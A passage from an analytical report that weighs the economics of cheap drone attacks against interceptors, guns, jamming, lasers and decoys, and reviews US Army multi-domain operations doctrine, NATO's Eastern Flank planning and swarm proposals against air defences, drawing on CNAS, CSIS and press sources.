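Interceptors range from cannon shells to missiles that cost as much as a small aircraft. The most useful price list is in *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) report on American defences against drones. The table adds the Ukrainian interceptor drone, with a price from Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones intercept more than 3,000 Shahed-type drones* (2026), and compares each price with that of a $35,000 attack drone.

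| Interceptor | Price per round | Price in attack drones |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mm cannon shell | $80 | 0.002 |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | Up to $3,000 on average | 0.1 |
| APKWS laser-guided rocket | $24,900 | 0.7 |
| Coyote interceptor drone | $126,500 | 3.6 |
| Stinger shoulder-fired missile | $480,000 | 14 |
| AMRAAM air-to-air missile | $1.37 million | 39 |
| PAC-3 Patriot interceptor | $4.19 million | 120 |
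| SM-6 naval missile | $5.95 million | 170 |

These prices vary with the budget year and what the buyer includes. CSIS gives $1.03 million for the AMRAAM. In *US Army awards $9.8 billion contract, enhancing readiness and lethality*, the U.S. Army announced the purchase of 1,970 Patriot interceptors with associated hardware, which comes to nearly $5 million each. Such differences don't change the comparison much. A Patriot interceptor costs far too much to fire at a Shahed, but the price of a laser-guided rocket is reasonable if it usually hits.

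### Whether the defender has to fire

The cost argument holds only if crews use expensive interceptors on cheap drones. Pettyjohn and Campbell, writing before the Iran war, complain that American forces do this "all too often". CSIS found that American crews rarely fired Patriots or SM-6s at cheap drones during that war, although the Gulf states may have done so in the first days. Helicopters and other aircraft shot down many of the drones with guns, but some used air-to-air missiles, some costing about $1 million each, nearly thirty times the price of a drone.

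Against ballistic missiles, however, CSIS sees no good substitute for Patriot, for the Standard missiles carried by warships, or for THAAD, an American system that intercepts ballistic missiles higher and farther away than Patriot can. Most of the Patriots and nearly all of the THAAD interceptors that the coalition fired were probably aimed at Iran's ballistic missiles. The resulting shortage is therefore weak evidence that cheap drones can empty the magazines of long-range batteries.

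The Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, can do the same job as a Patriot interceptor only when the target is a drone, since it cannot stop a ballistic missile. Popular comparisons often blur this distinction. Just Security, for example, compares the $2,500 Sting with a Patriot interceptor costing more than $3 million that "does the same job".

Decoys put more pressure on the crew to fire. Foam-and-plywood decoys make up roughly a third of Russia's mass drone attacks, according to a Ukrainian report cited by Air Force Times (2026). A crew that can't tell decoys from armed drones will want something cheap to fire at both.

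### How fast interceptors can be replaced

The fourth premise is correct for the most capable interceptors. The United States and its partners fired at least 1,700 Patriot interceptors in five weeks of the Iran war, nearly three years' production at the current rate of about 600 a year, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026). Only about half of that output goes to American forces. Ukraine and 17 other countries also want Patriots, and Ukraine alone used about 700 in four months of the previous winter, according to Just Security.

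By late July 2026, the United States had 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors left, roughly a third of its pre-war stock, according to CSIS estimates reported by Stars and Stripes (2026). It had 234 to 278 THAAD interceptors, down from 452. A month later, American and NATO officials called the shortage of Patriot missiles in Europe "beyond critical" (PBS News, *U.S. Patriot missile stocks in Europe 'beyond critical' due to Iran war*, 2026).

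More spending will not end the shortage quickly. In July the Pentagon raised the value of a seven-year Patriot contract to as much as $58.62 billion, and Lockheed Martin (2026), the manufacturer, expects to triple its capacity by the end of 2030. But CSIS calculates that more than four years can pass between a budget request and the delivery of the last missile it pays for. Park, in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, writes that the 3,203 Patriots in the Army's request for fiscal year 2027 should begin to arrive in May 2029, and concludes that the problem is now time rather than money. CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war* reports that General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, had warned that the shortage would last into 2030.

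Cheap interceptors are more plentiful. By January 2026 Ukraine was making 1,500 interceptor drones a day, according to United24 Media (2026). That is more than twice the number of Patriot interceptors Lockheed Martin makes in a year, and about eight times the Yelabuga plant's daily output of drones. American stocks of cheaper, shorter-range interceptors have also grown significantly, according to CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*.

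An attacker with only slow drones may therefore lose the production race. An attacker who also has ballistic missiles can use them to exhaust the scarce interceptors while the drones occupy the rest of the defence. This strategy is stronger than the one the cost argument usually describes, but it needs expensive missiles as well as cheap drones.

### Cost per leaker

Cost per leaker is the cost of the whole attack divided by the expected number of drones that get through. It therefore accounts for leakage, which a comparison of the prices of one drone and one interceptor leaves out. If each of the forty drones that attacked the hypothetical battery costs $100,000 and each interceptor costs $1 million, the attack costs $4 million and produces an expected 20.8 leakers, at about $192,000 each. The defence fires 24 interceptors worth $24 million.

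If a cheap outer layer of guns and interceptor drones first stops 70 per cent of the attack, twelve drones reach the battery. The battery fires once at each and lets 2.4 through on average. The attacker's cost per leaker rises to about $1.67 million, nearly nine times what it was without the outer layer.

Only part of this increase comes from the thinning. If the battery had still let through 52 per cent of arrivals, there would have been 6.2 leakers. The rest comes from bringing the attack below the battery's capacity of 24 shots. The crew also has twelve shots to spare, and a second shot at each survivor would reduce the leakers to about 0.5 and raise the cost per leaker to more than $8 million.

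If the outer layer used three $3,000 interceptor drones on every attacker, the drones would cost $360,000 and save the battery twelve interceptors worth $12 million.

However, an outer layer can also be saturated, which a fixed interception percentage doesn't account for. If the layer can stop no more than 28 drones, the number it stopped in the first attack, and the attacker sends 80, at least 52 will get past it.

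| Attack and defence | Cost of attack | Leakers | Cost per leaker | $1 million interceptors fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 drones, battery alone | $4 million | 20.8 | $192,000 | 24 |
| 40 drones, outer layer stops 28 | $4 million | 2.4 | $1.67 million | 12 |
| 80 drones, outer layer stops 28 | $8 million | 32.8 | $244,000 | 24 |

Doubling the size of the attack cuts the cost per leaker to about a seventh, nearly as low as it was before the defender bought the outer layer. The cost per leaker therefore depends on both the attack and the defence, and an attacker who can afford only small salvos may never achieve a low one.

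CSIS has made a similar calculation for Russia's attacks on Ukraine between September 2022 and December 2024. About 10 per cent of the drones in Ukrainian air force data reached their targets, so at $35,000 each Russia paid roughly $350,000 per target struck. The cheapest missile, the Kh-22, cost around $1 million per target struck. Even at $70,000 each, drones would have cost less, at about $700,000 per target. The data count decoys as Shaheds, so the real cost per hit may have been lower.

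But some weapons do far more damage than others when they get through. The Kh-22 carries a warhead of about 1,000 kilograms, and the Shahed one of about 50. By CSIS's figures, each kilogram of warhead that reaches a target costs about $7,000 by drone and $1,000 by missile. Drones are therefore better value against targets that a small warhead can wreck, such as a radar antenna, but poor value against a bridge or a bunker.

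### What the interceptor protects

In the case with the outer layer, the battery still spends $12 million to defeat part of a $4 million attack. By the usual exchange ratio it is losing, yet it stops all but 2.4 of forty drones. The ratio misleads because the defender's real alternative to firing is accepting the damage. A shot is worth taking if:

kill probability × damage prevented > price of the interceptor

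A $1 million interceptor with a kill probability of 0.8 breaks even if the drone would otherwise cause $1.25 million of damage. Firing it to protect a $50 million radar prevents an average of $40 million of damage, whether the drone cost $20,000 or $200,000, but using it to protect a $500,000 warehouse loses money. This is why CSIS can call a $1 million air-to-air missile better than letting a drone through and still reject it as a long-term solution.

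Replacement prices can understate the damage. The United States has received only 13 of the radars that direct THAAD batteries, so if it lost several, it could not replace them for some time at any price. Pettyjohn and Campbell likewise accept the use of expensive interceptors to protect ships or people.

When interceptors are scarce, the calculation also has to include what each one could stop later. Suppose a crew has one left and estimates a 50% chance that a ballistic missile will arrive before resupply and do $20 million of damage if not intercepted. If the interceptor has an 80% chance of success against either target, keeping it prevents an average of $8 million of damage (0.5 × 0.8 × $20 million). Firing it at a drone makes sense only if the drone would do more than $10 million of damage, eight times the original break-even point. Crews with depleted stocks should therefore let more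 drones through. Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, expects the United States and its partners to take more risks of this kind.

### Whether cheap defences can keep up

Analysts have disagreed for years about how far cheap defences can offset cheap attackers. The Strategist's *Not just drones, but massed swarms of them. Defences can’t cope* (2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), argues that attackers can win by either saturating or exhausting a defence, and that none of the available answers is adequate. Pettyjohn and Campbell, by contrast, think the right mix of defences would work, but that the Pentagon has bought far too few and could lose a war over Taiwan to massed Chinese drones.

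Pettyjohn and Campbell cite a successful defence by a US Army brigade protecting eight bases in the Middle East, which shot down 93 of about 115 attacking drones between October 2023 and February 2024. Most of the soldiers who fired were not air-defence specialists, and they had between 30 seconds and two minutes to detect, identify and engage each drone by hand. The attacks were small, however, and never threatened to exhaust the defences. For larger attacks, Pettyjohn and Campbell want software to speed up identification.

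*The Coming Swarm Might Be Dead on Arrival* (Shmuel, 2018), published in War on the Rocks, argues that armies can defeat large swarms with guns. It reasons that a weapon cannot be cheap, fast, manoeuvrable and long-ranged at once, so a very large swarm must consist of simple machines. These would be slow, low-flying and fragile, much like the early aeroplanes that armies learned to shoot down. In Shmuel's view, swarms look unbeatable only because Western armies have given up cheap air defences and kept expensive ones.

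### Interceptor drones and the move to jets

An interceptor drone is a small, fast drone that rams an attacker or explodes beside it. A crew launches the drone after detecting an attacker, and an operator usually steers it using its camera feed. Pettyjohn and Campbell point out that it can also wait in the air for a threat.

ASPI's July 2025 article called interceptor drones promising but immature. Ukraine has since made them a main part of its defence. Ukrainska Pravda reported that one model, the P1-Sun, had shot down more than 3,000 Shahed-type drones in 2026 by late April. Hvozdiar, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, said that interceptor drones let Ukraine stop up to 90 per cent of the Shaheds, though that figure may describe the best nights. The economics still look sound, because even if every kill took ten interceptors at $3,000 each, they would cost less than one Shahed.

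ASPI also objected that short range would prevent these drones from defending wide areas. Ukraine has begun to launch them from a transport aircraft and to let operators control them from hundreds of kilometres away, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Defense Forces Receive Twice as Many Interceptor Drones in 2026* (2026). Both measures extend the area one crew can cover.

Speed is the more serious limit. An interceptor must be faster than its target, and Russia has responded by replacing propellers with jet engines. According to Hoffmann (2026), in *NATO Must Prepare for Russian Missile Swarms*, the newest models reach 600 kilometres per hour or more and fly higher than simple interceptor drones can climb. At that speed a drone would cover its last 15 kilometres in 90 seconds instead of five minutes. Ukrainian military intelligence estimates that Russia makes about 3,000 of the two main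 jet models a month, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia builds 3,000 jet drones monthly to counter Ukrainian interceptors, HUR says*.

The change supports Shmuel's rule about capability and price. Hoffmann estimates that the jet weapons cost $150,000 to $250,000 each, against about $50,000 for the propeller drone, so cheap interceptors have forced Russia to pay three to five times as much per weapon. They have not forced it to stop building weapons in large numbers, as Shmuel expected. If Hoffmann's prices and the Ukrainian estimate are both right, Russia is spending $450 million to $750 million a month on the jet weapons.

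Defenders can fit jet engines to their interceptors too. *Ukrainian companies developing jet-powered interceptor UAVs* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that at least two Ukrainian companies were testing such designs in June 2026. One had shot down a Russian drone, though not a jet-powered one. Hoffmann reports that Ukrainian units have had some success with converted small cruise missiles, but Western factories make too few small jet engines to supply both attack weapons and interceptors. For now, the attacker has the advantage in this part of the contest, but at a much higher price than the original argument assumed.

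### Guns and rockets

A modern anti-aircraft gun uses radar or a laser rangefinder to predict where the target will be, and its shells can burst near the target and spray fragments. The shells are cheap, but a kill may take a great many of them. A gun that fires 3,000 rounds a minute at $80 a round uses $4,000 of ammunition a second, so a five-second burst costs $20,000, more than half the price of a Shahed. Slower fire would save ammunition, but Pettyjohn and Campbell judge the 30 mm cannon on the US Army's newer air-defence vehicle, at 200 rounds a minute, too slow to stop small drones reliably.

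Shmuel preferred larger shells because one might destroy several drones at once. A 105 mm round costs $3,000 and might destroy drones within 50 metres of its burst, a sphere of more than 500,000 cubic metres. This is the strongest case for area weapons, but the radius is an assumption based on the shell's effect on people on the ground. Two drones more than 100 metres apart could not both be inside the sphere, so against a loose formation each shell would destroy at most one drone. That would still be good value if the shell hit.

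Historical loss figures are a limited guide to how well guns would stop drones. Shmuel reports that anti-aircraft guns caused 13 to 44 per cent of aircraft losses in early 1944, but this does not show what share of attacking aircraft they shot down. Bombers also flew repeated raids, so guns that shot down one in twenty each time could wear down an air force in a few weeks. Guns must stop a one-way drone on its only flight.

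Guns also protect only a small area. A gun with a range of 5 kilometres covers about 80 square kilometres, a hundredth of the area covered by a missile with ten times the range. Shmuel's answer was to build many guns and link them to a shared sensor network. Europe has not done this, and Hoffmann says too few suitable guns are available. Falling shells are also a danger in towns.

Laser-guided rockets fall between guns and missiles in price and range, and they fit on trucks and helicopters. Demand has been high enough that in June 2025 the United States diverted a shipment meant for Ukraine to its own forces in the Middle East.

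### Jamming

Jamming can cut a drone off from its operator or from satellite navigation, while spoofing sends it off course with false satellite signals. Neither uses an interceptor, so an extra target costs the defender almost nothing. According to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, a Ukrainian air force official claimed in early 2026 that electronic warfare neutralises nearly half of the attacking drones on some nights.

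Jamming rarely stays effective for long. Russia has repeatedly fitted its drones with antennas that resist interference better, and Ukraine has repeatedly improved its jammers. Ukraine's monthly interception rate against these drones rose from 77 per cent in February 2024 to 97 per cent in May, which an apparent Russian technical report attributed to a flaw in the antenna design. If each drone cost $35,000, the cost per drone that got through rose from about $150,000 to nearly $1.2 million. Russia then fixed the flaw. A drone that can recognise its target without outside signals would be immune to jamming, but the necessary sensors would make it more expensive.

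### Lasers and microwaves

A high-energy laser holds a beam on one spot until the heat destroys the drone. Each shot costs little, and the laser can keep firing while it has power and cooling, which supporters often describe as an endless magazine. However, it can engage only one drone at a time. If it needs six seconds to burn one drone and turn to the next, it can stop ten in a 60-second window. If forty drones arrived together in that window, thirty would get past it.

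Dust, humidity and bad weather weaken the beam too. The US Army sent four 50-kilowatt lasers to the Middle East in 2024, where soldiers found them cumbersome and ineffective. Pettyjohn and Campbell write that by September 2025 the Pentagon had spent $3.3 billion over ten years on laser and microwave weapons without making any of them fully operational. The same money would have bought about 26,000 Coyotes, which they consider the most effective counter-drone weapon during the 2023–24 attacks on American bases, but the Army bought fewer than 400 in 2022 and 2023.

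High-power microwave weapons damage or disable electronics with pulses of energy. They can affect every drone in the beam at once, so they come closest to removing the channel limit. Pettyjohn and Campbell consider them the most promising defence against swarms. The Army has received four, and one performed well in an exercise in the Philippines in May 2025.

One exercise is weak evidence for such a large claim. The report's claim also covers only the Pentagon's two smallest classes of drone, which weigh up to about 25 kilograms, while a Shahed weighs roughly 200. The weapon's range is only a few kilometres. A slow drone crosses 3 kilometres in a minute, so if the pulse fails there may be no time to try another defence. A large air base would need several weapons, and their pulses can damage friendly electronics.

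### Dispersal, hardening and decoys

Passive defences reduce the harm from leakers, and they still work when the magazine is empty. Camouflage and dispersal make targets harder to find, while shelters, earth walls and nets limit the damage from a hit. In Hughes's terms, they add staying power. If it took two hits to disable each vehicle in the battery, the 20.8 leakers from the forty-drone attack could disable at most 10.4 vehicles instead of 20.8, and the attacker would pay about $385,000 for each vehicle disabled.

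Decoys can do more without requiring the battery to fire extra interceptors. If three convincing dummies stood among the targets for every real vehicle, and the drones chose between them at random, only a quarter of the leakers, 5.2, would hit a real vehicle, at about $770,000 per hit. Ukraine has used wooden decoys extensively, and Pettyjohn and Campbell credit them with drawing expensive Russian munitions.

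Shelters can protect spare interceptors and sleeping crews, but a radar has to stand in the open to work. Dispersal slows the defender's operations and complicates supply, as it does for the attacker's launchers. A wooden dummy radar may fool a camera but not a drone that detects radio signals. A better dummy has to give off heat and transmit like a real radar, which makes it more expensive, so the defender can afford fewer.

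## The place of massed drones in multi-domain operations doctrine

US Army doctrine calls for defeating long-range air defences with a combination of ground-launched missiles, aircraft, satellites, electronic attack and advancing troops. Cheap drones also have a role, but a smaller one than the case for swarms might suggest. The Army calls this way of fighting multi-domain operations, after the five domains of land, air, sea, space and cyberspace.

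The founding text of multi-domain operations is *The U.S. Army in Multi-Domain Operations, 2028*, published in 2018 by the Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC) as Pamphlet 525-3-1. The pamphlet is a concept, a proposal for how the Army might fight about ten years later, and it guides experiments and purchases. Doctrine, by contrast, is what the Army teaches its soldiers to do now.

### Penetrate, dis-integrate, exploit

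TRADOC mainly worried that a war would end before American reinforcements could arrive. Russia or China might seize a neighbour's territory within days while its missiles and air defences kept American forces at a distance. TRADOC thought American forces were poorly prepared for this because they still expected to control the air and sea and wear the enemy down from there before the army moved in. It used Russia as its model opponent and assumed that China's forces worked similarly enough.

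Under the concept, Army missile units already in the region start to neutralise the enemy's long-range missiles and air defences as soon as fighting begins, in order to penetrate the defences. Troops on the spot slow the invasion, and reinforcements travel towards it by several routes at once.

Dis-integrating the defences means breaking the links that make them work as one system, by destroying or disrupting parts such as command posts and sensors. American and allied forces finish neutralising the long-range weapons and begin on the medium-range ones. Ground troops may also threaten something the enemy has to defend, so that hidden batteries must either fire and reveal themselves or let the troops through.

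Divisions and their brigades are mainly responsible for exploiting the gap. They advance, cut enemy units off from one another and defeat them before the network recovers.

TRADOC expected the steps to overlap. It hoped to manage the first two within days and to defeat the enemy within weeks, but it thought no one could completely dis-integrate the defences of an opponent as strong as Russia or China. Given time, such an opponent would reorganise and repair what was left. Commanders should therefore aim for a "window of superiority", a limited time and place in which the defences don't work. An attack can open such a window without destroying any batteries, provided they are silent or out of interceptors when the aircraft and troops pass through.

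### Convergence and stimulate-see-strike

TRADOC defines convergence as the "rapid and continuous integration" of capabilities from every domain to overpower the enemy. The American services already combined their efforts occasionally, each planning its own part. TRADOC wanted them to do so constantly, and fast enough to use openings that last only minutes.

It saw two benefits in combining different capabilities. First, they can make up for one another's weaknesses, as when jamming hides an approaching missile from a radar. Second, they give the commander a choice of attacks, all of which the enemy has to guard against. If a headquarters has three independent ways of finding and striking a hidden battery, each with a 40 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 per cent.

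The most elaborate form of convergence is "stimulate-see-strike". The attacker first provokes the enemy into switching on a radar or firing, for example by presenting a decoy that resembles an aircraft or a command post. A sensor chosen for the expected reaction then locates whatever responded, and a weapon strikes it. In one of TRADOC's examples, enemy rocket launchers fire at a decoy command post, and a radar or a high-altitude balloon detects them. Staff have to analyse and pass on the location within minutes, because the enemy is exposed only briefly.

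These combinations take careful planning, so TRADOC intended them for use against long-range systems. It expected each Russian field formation to have several dozen of these. Medium-range artillery and rocket launchers number in the hundreds, so TRADOC wanted to target them with simpler pairings of one sensor and one weapon that troops could repeat quickly.

Enemy crews may respond by firing less and hiding more. TRADOC accepted that this would make them harder to find but still counted it as a success, because a battery that stays silent to save itself leaves friendly forces free to move. In the terms used for radar-hunting missiles in Ukraine, the attack has suppressed the battery without destroying it.

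### What the 2018 concept asks of launchers and drones

The concept's main weapon against long-range defences is the ground-launched missile or rocket. TRADOC called these long-range precision fires the "lowest cost, lowest risk, and most responsive" way to attack targets deep in enemy territory. They need no escort to suppress defences on the way, and they can stay ready to fire until a target appears. TRADOC expected them to overwhelm the short-range defences around a battery. It also expected mobile, dispersed launchers to be harder for the enemy to find, which recent wars support only in part.

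This is close to the argument for distributed fires, but the weapons are not drones and are not especially cheap. TRADOC also conceded that they work best against stationary targets because they take a long time to arrive, and it assigned moving targets mainly to stealthy aircraft. By the same reasoning, slow propeller-driven drones are even less suited to attacking mobile batteries.

Cheap drones appear in the concept under "expendable" reconnaissance, together with sensors dropped by aircraft or fired from guns. Their two tasks are to refine the location of a target that another source has found only roughly, and to provoke air defences into reacting so that a different sensor can record the reaction. A drone sent to provoke a reaction has done its job once a radar switches on, even if the crew then shoots it down. One drone may be enough, and it doesn't need to communicate with others.

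Artificial intelligence also has a role, mostly in analysis. TRADOC wanted software to search large volumes of surveillance data for targets, prompt one sensor to check what another had found, and pass the result quickly to a weapon.

TRADOC's 2018 concept gave autonomous swarms no role, although Gorrell and colleagues had proposed swarming against A2/AD two years earlier. Later writers, including Bolen with his "swarm maneuver group" and Jensen with his Kaliningrad case, added swarms to the Army's framework.

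### Field armies, corps and the first task force

The concept divides the work between several levels of headquarters. A field army is a headquarters stationed permanently near one powerful opponent. In peacetime it plans with allies and studies that opponent's radars, missiles and habits, which TRADOC thought could take months or years. In war it commands two or more corps, leads the destruction of the enemy's long-range missiles, and connects national assets such as satellites to the units that fire.

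A corps normally arrives from elsewhere and commands two or more divisions. It helps the field army against long-range systems, but its main task is to destroy the medium-range artillery and rockets that would stop the divisions from advancing. The overall commander can also give a corps responsibility for long-range air defences in a particular area. If no corps has arrived, the field army takes on some of the medium-range work.

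U.S. Army Futures Command wanted four levels of headquarters, from the division up, to fight at the same time. This was a change for an army that had organised itself around brigades, which are smaller than divisions, in Iraq and Afghanistan. According to the command's *The U.S. Army Concept for Maneuver in Multi-Domain Operations, 2028-2040* (2020), opponents there had never threatened to defeat an American unit larger than a platoon. Under the command's scheme, the attack on long-range air defences belongs several levels above the units that fly most small drones.

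The Army also began to build a new kind of unit for the opening attack. In 2017 its chief of staff ordered the design and testing of multi-domain task forces, which combine long-range missiles and air defence with specialists in electronic warfare, space, cyberspace and information. They would be based within range of the enemy's weapons before a war, so that they could start wearing down its defences. The first experimental task force, in the Pacific, combined an artillery brigade with an enlarged headquarters and a detachment for intelligence, cyberspace, electronic warfare and space.

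TRADOC reported that in exercises during 2018 this task force linked systems and services in ways nobody had managed before. Its most important finding was that jamming, cyber operations and similar measures helped prepare successful strikes on ships and aircraft. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because TRADOC was assessing its own idea, published no figures, and did not name ground-based air defences among the targets.

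### From concept to doctrine

The Army made the concept doctrine in October 2022 with a new edition of Field Manual 3-0, its main operations manual. Stenson (2022), in *US Army Training and Doctrine Command updates Army capstone doctrine*, describes multidomain operations as the latest of four major operational concepts since 1986.

The definition became much broader in the U.S. Army's *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022), where the term covers any "combined arms employment of joint and Army capabilities" that gains and uses an advantage over an enemy ("joint" means belonging to more than one service). The definition does not mention A2/AD, and the Army now counts every operation as multidomain, since even a small unit relies on satellites. The older sequence remains in the manual's introduction, where forces from all domains defeat the enemy's missiles and air defences so that ground troops can exploit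 the opening.

The manual is also more cautious than the concept about help from other services. It warns that air, space and cyber support will not always be available, and that commanders who ask for it at short notice should not make their plans depend on it. The U.S. Army tells leaders they can "mass combat power from dispersed positions", which is the central idea of distributed fires.

The Army revised the manual in March 2025. *Army FM 3-0 (March 2025)* (Maxwell, 2025) quotes the new definition in full, and it is almost identical to the old one. The changes that concern drones are in the list of "imperatives", the things that Army forces must do to win at an acceptable cost. In 2022 one imperative was to make first contact with the enemy using the smallest element possible. Since 2025 it has been to use "sensors, unmanned systems, or the smallest element possible", according to the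 U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve 'drone dominance'* (2026). Another imperative now requires units to protect themselves against constant observation. The revision also added examples from the war in Ukraine.

Sending a drone ahead of a soldier resembles the 2018 idea of expendable reconnaissance. It saves lives and reveals the enemy but does not require many drones.

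In March 2026 the Army announced a wider overhaul of its drone doctrine. It now gives soldiers new drones first and writes doctrine from their experience, rather than spending years on a manual before the equipment arrives. Richard Creed, who directs the Army's doctrine office, said that most of the previous year's effort had gone into fielding drones and learning to use them. The Army was then finishing a manual on the tactical use of small drones and revising another on how to defeat them. It announced nothing about using massed drones against long-range air defences. Because doctrine now follows experience, this gap may exist only because the Army has no experience of such use yet.

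### NATO's eastern flank and Kaliningrad

The Army's plans for Europe come closer to the argument for massed cheap weapons. In July 2025 General Christopher Donahue, commander of US Army forces in Europe and Africa, announced the Eastern Flank Deterrence Line at a conference in Wiesbaden, Germany. It is a plan for new equipment, shared data and common standards rather than a row of fortifications. Senior officers use the name for any land border in Europe between NATO allies and Russia, according to NTSA's *Army Formulates Plans to Deter Russia's Growing War Machine*. Work began with the Baltic states.

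Speaking about Kaliningrad, Donahue said, "You can now take down A2AD bubbles from the ground," according to the U.S. Army's *Transcript* (2025). He said that the exclave is only about 47 miles (76 kilometres) wide, with NATO members around it, and that the Army had planned how to break its defences faster than ever. A month earlier in London, he had said the purpose of breaking them was to secure air operations farther east, Janes reported.

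Donahue's plan has ground forces clear the way for the aircraft, as in TRADOC's concept. This reverses the order Krepinevich and colleagues described in 2003, in which the Air Force went first.

The claim is hard to assess because Donahue gave no figures for the weapons needed, the likely losses or the time, and because a speech meant to deter Russia has to sound confident. He said the Army had "already developed" the plan. But three months later Lieutenant General Charles Costanza, commander of the Army's V Corps, was still talking about getting available equipment to soldiers for a "proof-of-concept" before expanding it, according to Defense News' *How the US Army, NATO are creating a new Eastern Flank Deterrence* (2025). At least some of the capability was therefore unproven.

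Kaliningrad is also an unusually favourable case. Few other defended areas are so small or have hostile territory on every landward side, so success there would be weak evidence that the approach would work in the western Pacific. Attacking Kaliningrad would also mean attacking Russian territory, which could raise the risk of nuclear use. TRADOC's concept assumed that neither side would use nuclear weapons, because their use would require a different approach.

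Cheap drones have a clearer place in this plan than in the 2018 concept. Blanco's *Forging the Eastern Flank Deterrence Line* (2026) explains that V Corps hopes to make Russia choose between spending expensive munitions on cheap uncrewed systems and saving the munitions but leaving its own troops exposed. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative*, which uses a slightly different name for the plan, also describes precision strikes from "attritable platforms", which are cheap enough to lose.

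But these drones are mainly meant to offset the size of a Russian invasion force, which Donahue put at about 22 divisions. Blanco lists them alongside rocket launchers, attack helicopters and guided missiles, and does not describe a swarm. In his account, artificial intelligence sorts data, helps staff plan and directs weapons towards threats that sensors have found. One artillery battalion was still trying to fit a language model into its planning.

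Donahue also asked industry for a launcher that could both attack and defend, work with or without a crew, and fire any ally's munitions. He wanted each munition to cost less than whatever it shoots down. That is a sensible goal for a defence against drones, though it need not hold for every shot.

### Dependence on networks

Convergence requires a great deal of communication. A satellite or balloon has to send data to a headquarters, which must send the target's location to a launcher that may belong to another service or country. An enemy that jams or hacks those links could stop the attack without attacking a launcher.

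In the earlier example, three independent ways of striking a battery gave a 78 per cent chance of success. If all three depend on one network that works 70 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 55 per cent. A fourth way raises it only to 61 per cent, and no number of extra sensors or drones can raise it above 70 per cent. Wilkening described this problem, called common-mode failure, in missile defences, but here it affects the attacker.

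The Army acknowledged the danger in 2018, when TRADOC listed two important technical gaps. The services had no shared picture of the battlefield, and they could not reliably pass a target from any service's sensor to any service's weapon. TRADOC wanted backup channels and simple data formats that would get through jamming. V Corps is relying partly on mesh networks, in which messages can take another route when one link fails. This removes some single points of failure, but it does not help when jamming covers every route or when the units share a software fault.

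### Slow coordination between services and allies

Even if the network is perfect, someone still has to approve the requests it carries. The U.S. Army warns commanders that air, space and cyber operations follow separate planning cycles, each with its own rules for requesting support. TRADOC found that few officers had access to many of the most important electronic and cyber capabilities, and that some of these required approval from a cabinet secretary or higher.

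Suppose a radar switches on and drives away 15 minutes later. Staff need two minutes to identify it and eight to get another service's approval and clear the airspace. The crew needs one minute to fire, and the missile flies for five, so it arrives after 16 minutes, one minute too late. Halving the flight time would save two and a half minutes, but halving the approval time would save four, so faster approval may help more than better weapons.

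Working with allies adds further delays. TRADOC assumed that allied forces would be interoperable enough to fight together. The 2022 manual more realistically warns that incompatible equipment, language or secrecy rules may prevent partners from sharing a digital map of the battle, and it suggests using liaison officers, messengers and voice calls instead. These methods work, but they are too slow for stimulate-see-strike, which allows only minutes. In his 2025 speech, Donahue said that two countries could buy the same weapon and still be unable to use it together because they had no common operating system. He called this a matter of trust that the allies could solve, and his proposed common launcher and fire controls are meant to solve part of it.

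### Judging whether a strike has worked

There is no agreed way to measure how far fires have dis-integrated a defence. TRADOC defines an enemy weapon as neutralised when it cannot interfere with a particular operation, and a force as defeated when it has temporarily or permanently lost the means or the will to fight. It gives no numerical threshold for either stage, and no test that an observer could apply during a battle.

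If a strike wrecks three of the ten radars covering a corridor and the other seven stop transmitting, a staff that counts wrecks would report 30 per cent success, while one that counts active radars would report 100 per cent. The second report could get pilots killed if the seven crews are only waiting for aircraft to come closer, as TRADOC expected some crews to do.

American and Israeli officials had similar difficulty counting surviving launchers in Iran in 2026. Their totals differed, probably in large part because they did not treat buried launchers the same way.

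Without a measure, it is also hard to decide what to buy or fire. TRADOC warned that limited munitions stocks could lead to defeat, and wanted one plan for allocating them when several services could hit the same target. Such a plan has to compare, say, ten missiles with fifty drones or an hour of jamming. Counting destroyed vehicles would undervalue the jamming, while counting silent radars would treat an hour's silence as equal to permanent destruction.

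### Delegated initiative

Under mission command, a U.S. Army commander explains the purpose of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it, so that they can continue if communications fail. The Army combines this with detailed central planning, and tells units to keep paper maps in case the digital ones fail. TRADOC extended the idea across the services, calling for units that see the same opportunity to cooperate on their own initiative, even at some risk and without perfect coordination. It also wanted brigades to be able to keep attacking on their own for three or four days.

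Delegation works well for ground troops, who can see much of what they need to know, but it is less suited to a coordinated attack on air defences. A launcher crew without communications may know that its task is to open a corridor, but not whether the radar has moved or another crew has already fired at it. Saturation also depends on timing. The hypothetical battery was overwhelmed because forty drones arrived within 60 seconds, which isolated crews acting on their own judgement would rarely achieve. They could follow a timetable agreed in advance, but would then lose the flexibility that convergence is supposed to provide.

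A local commander's initiative cannot replace permissions that only a distant headquarters can give. TRADOC wanted authority to use electronic, cyber and space weapons to be granted earlier and to lower levels, but it could only assume that governments would agree. It also admitted that Army training did not always require junior leaders to make such decisions. Two years later, U.S. Army Futures Command was still asking how units would manoeuvre when command and control broke down.

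## Proposed swarm formations and how they have been tested

US Army doctrine gives swarms no task of their own against long-range air defences, so the detailed proposals come from individual officers, research institutes and a short-lived Pentagon test team. Some proposals would use drones to jam radars, others to search for ships, and others to saturate the defences with more drones than the crews could handle. Saturation has been tested the least of the three.

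### A swarm that jams

In July 2015 the Pentagon's testing office gave a small team in Hawaii one year to work out how a swarm could help aircraft get through an integrated air defence system. *Breaking Integrated Air Defence with Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarms* (Filbert, 2016) describes the effort. The team had to produce a concept of employment, which explains what a new capability is for and how it fits with the forces around it. Filbert argued that the lack of one made it hard to define what equipment the services needed.

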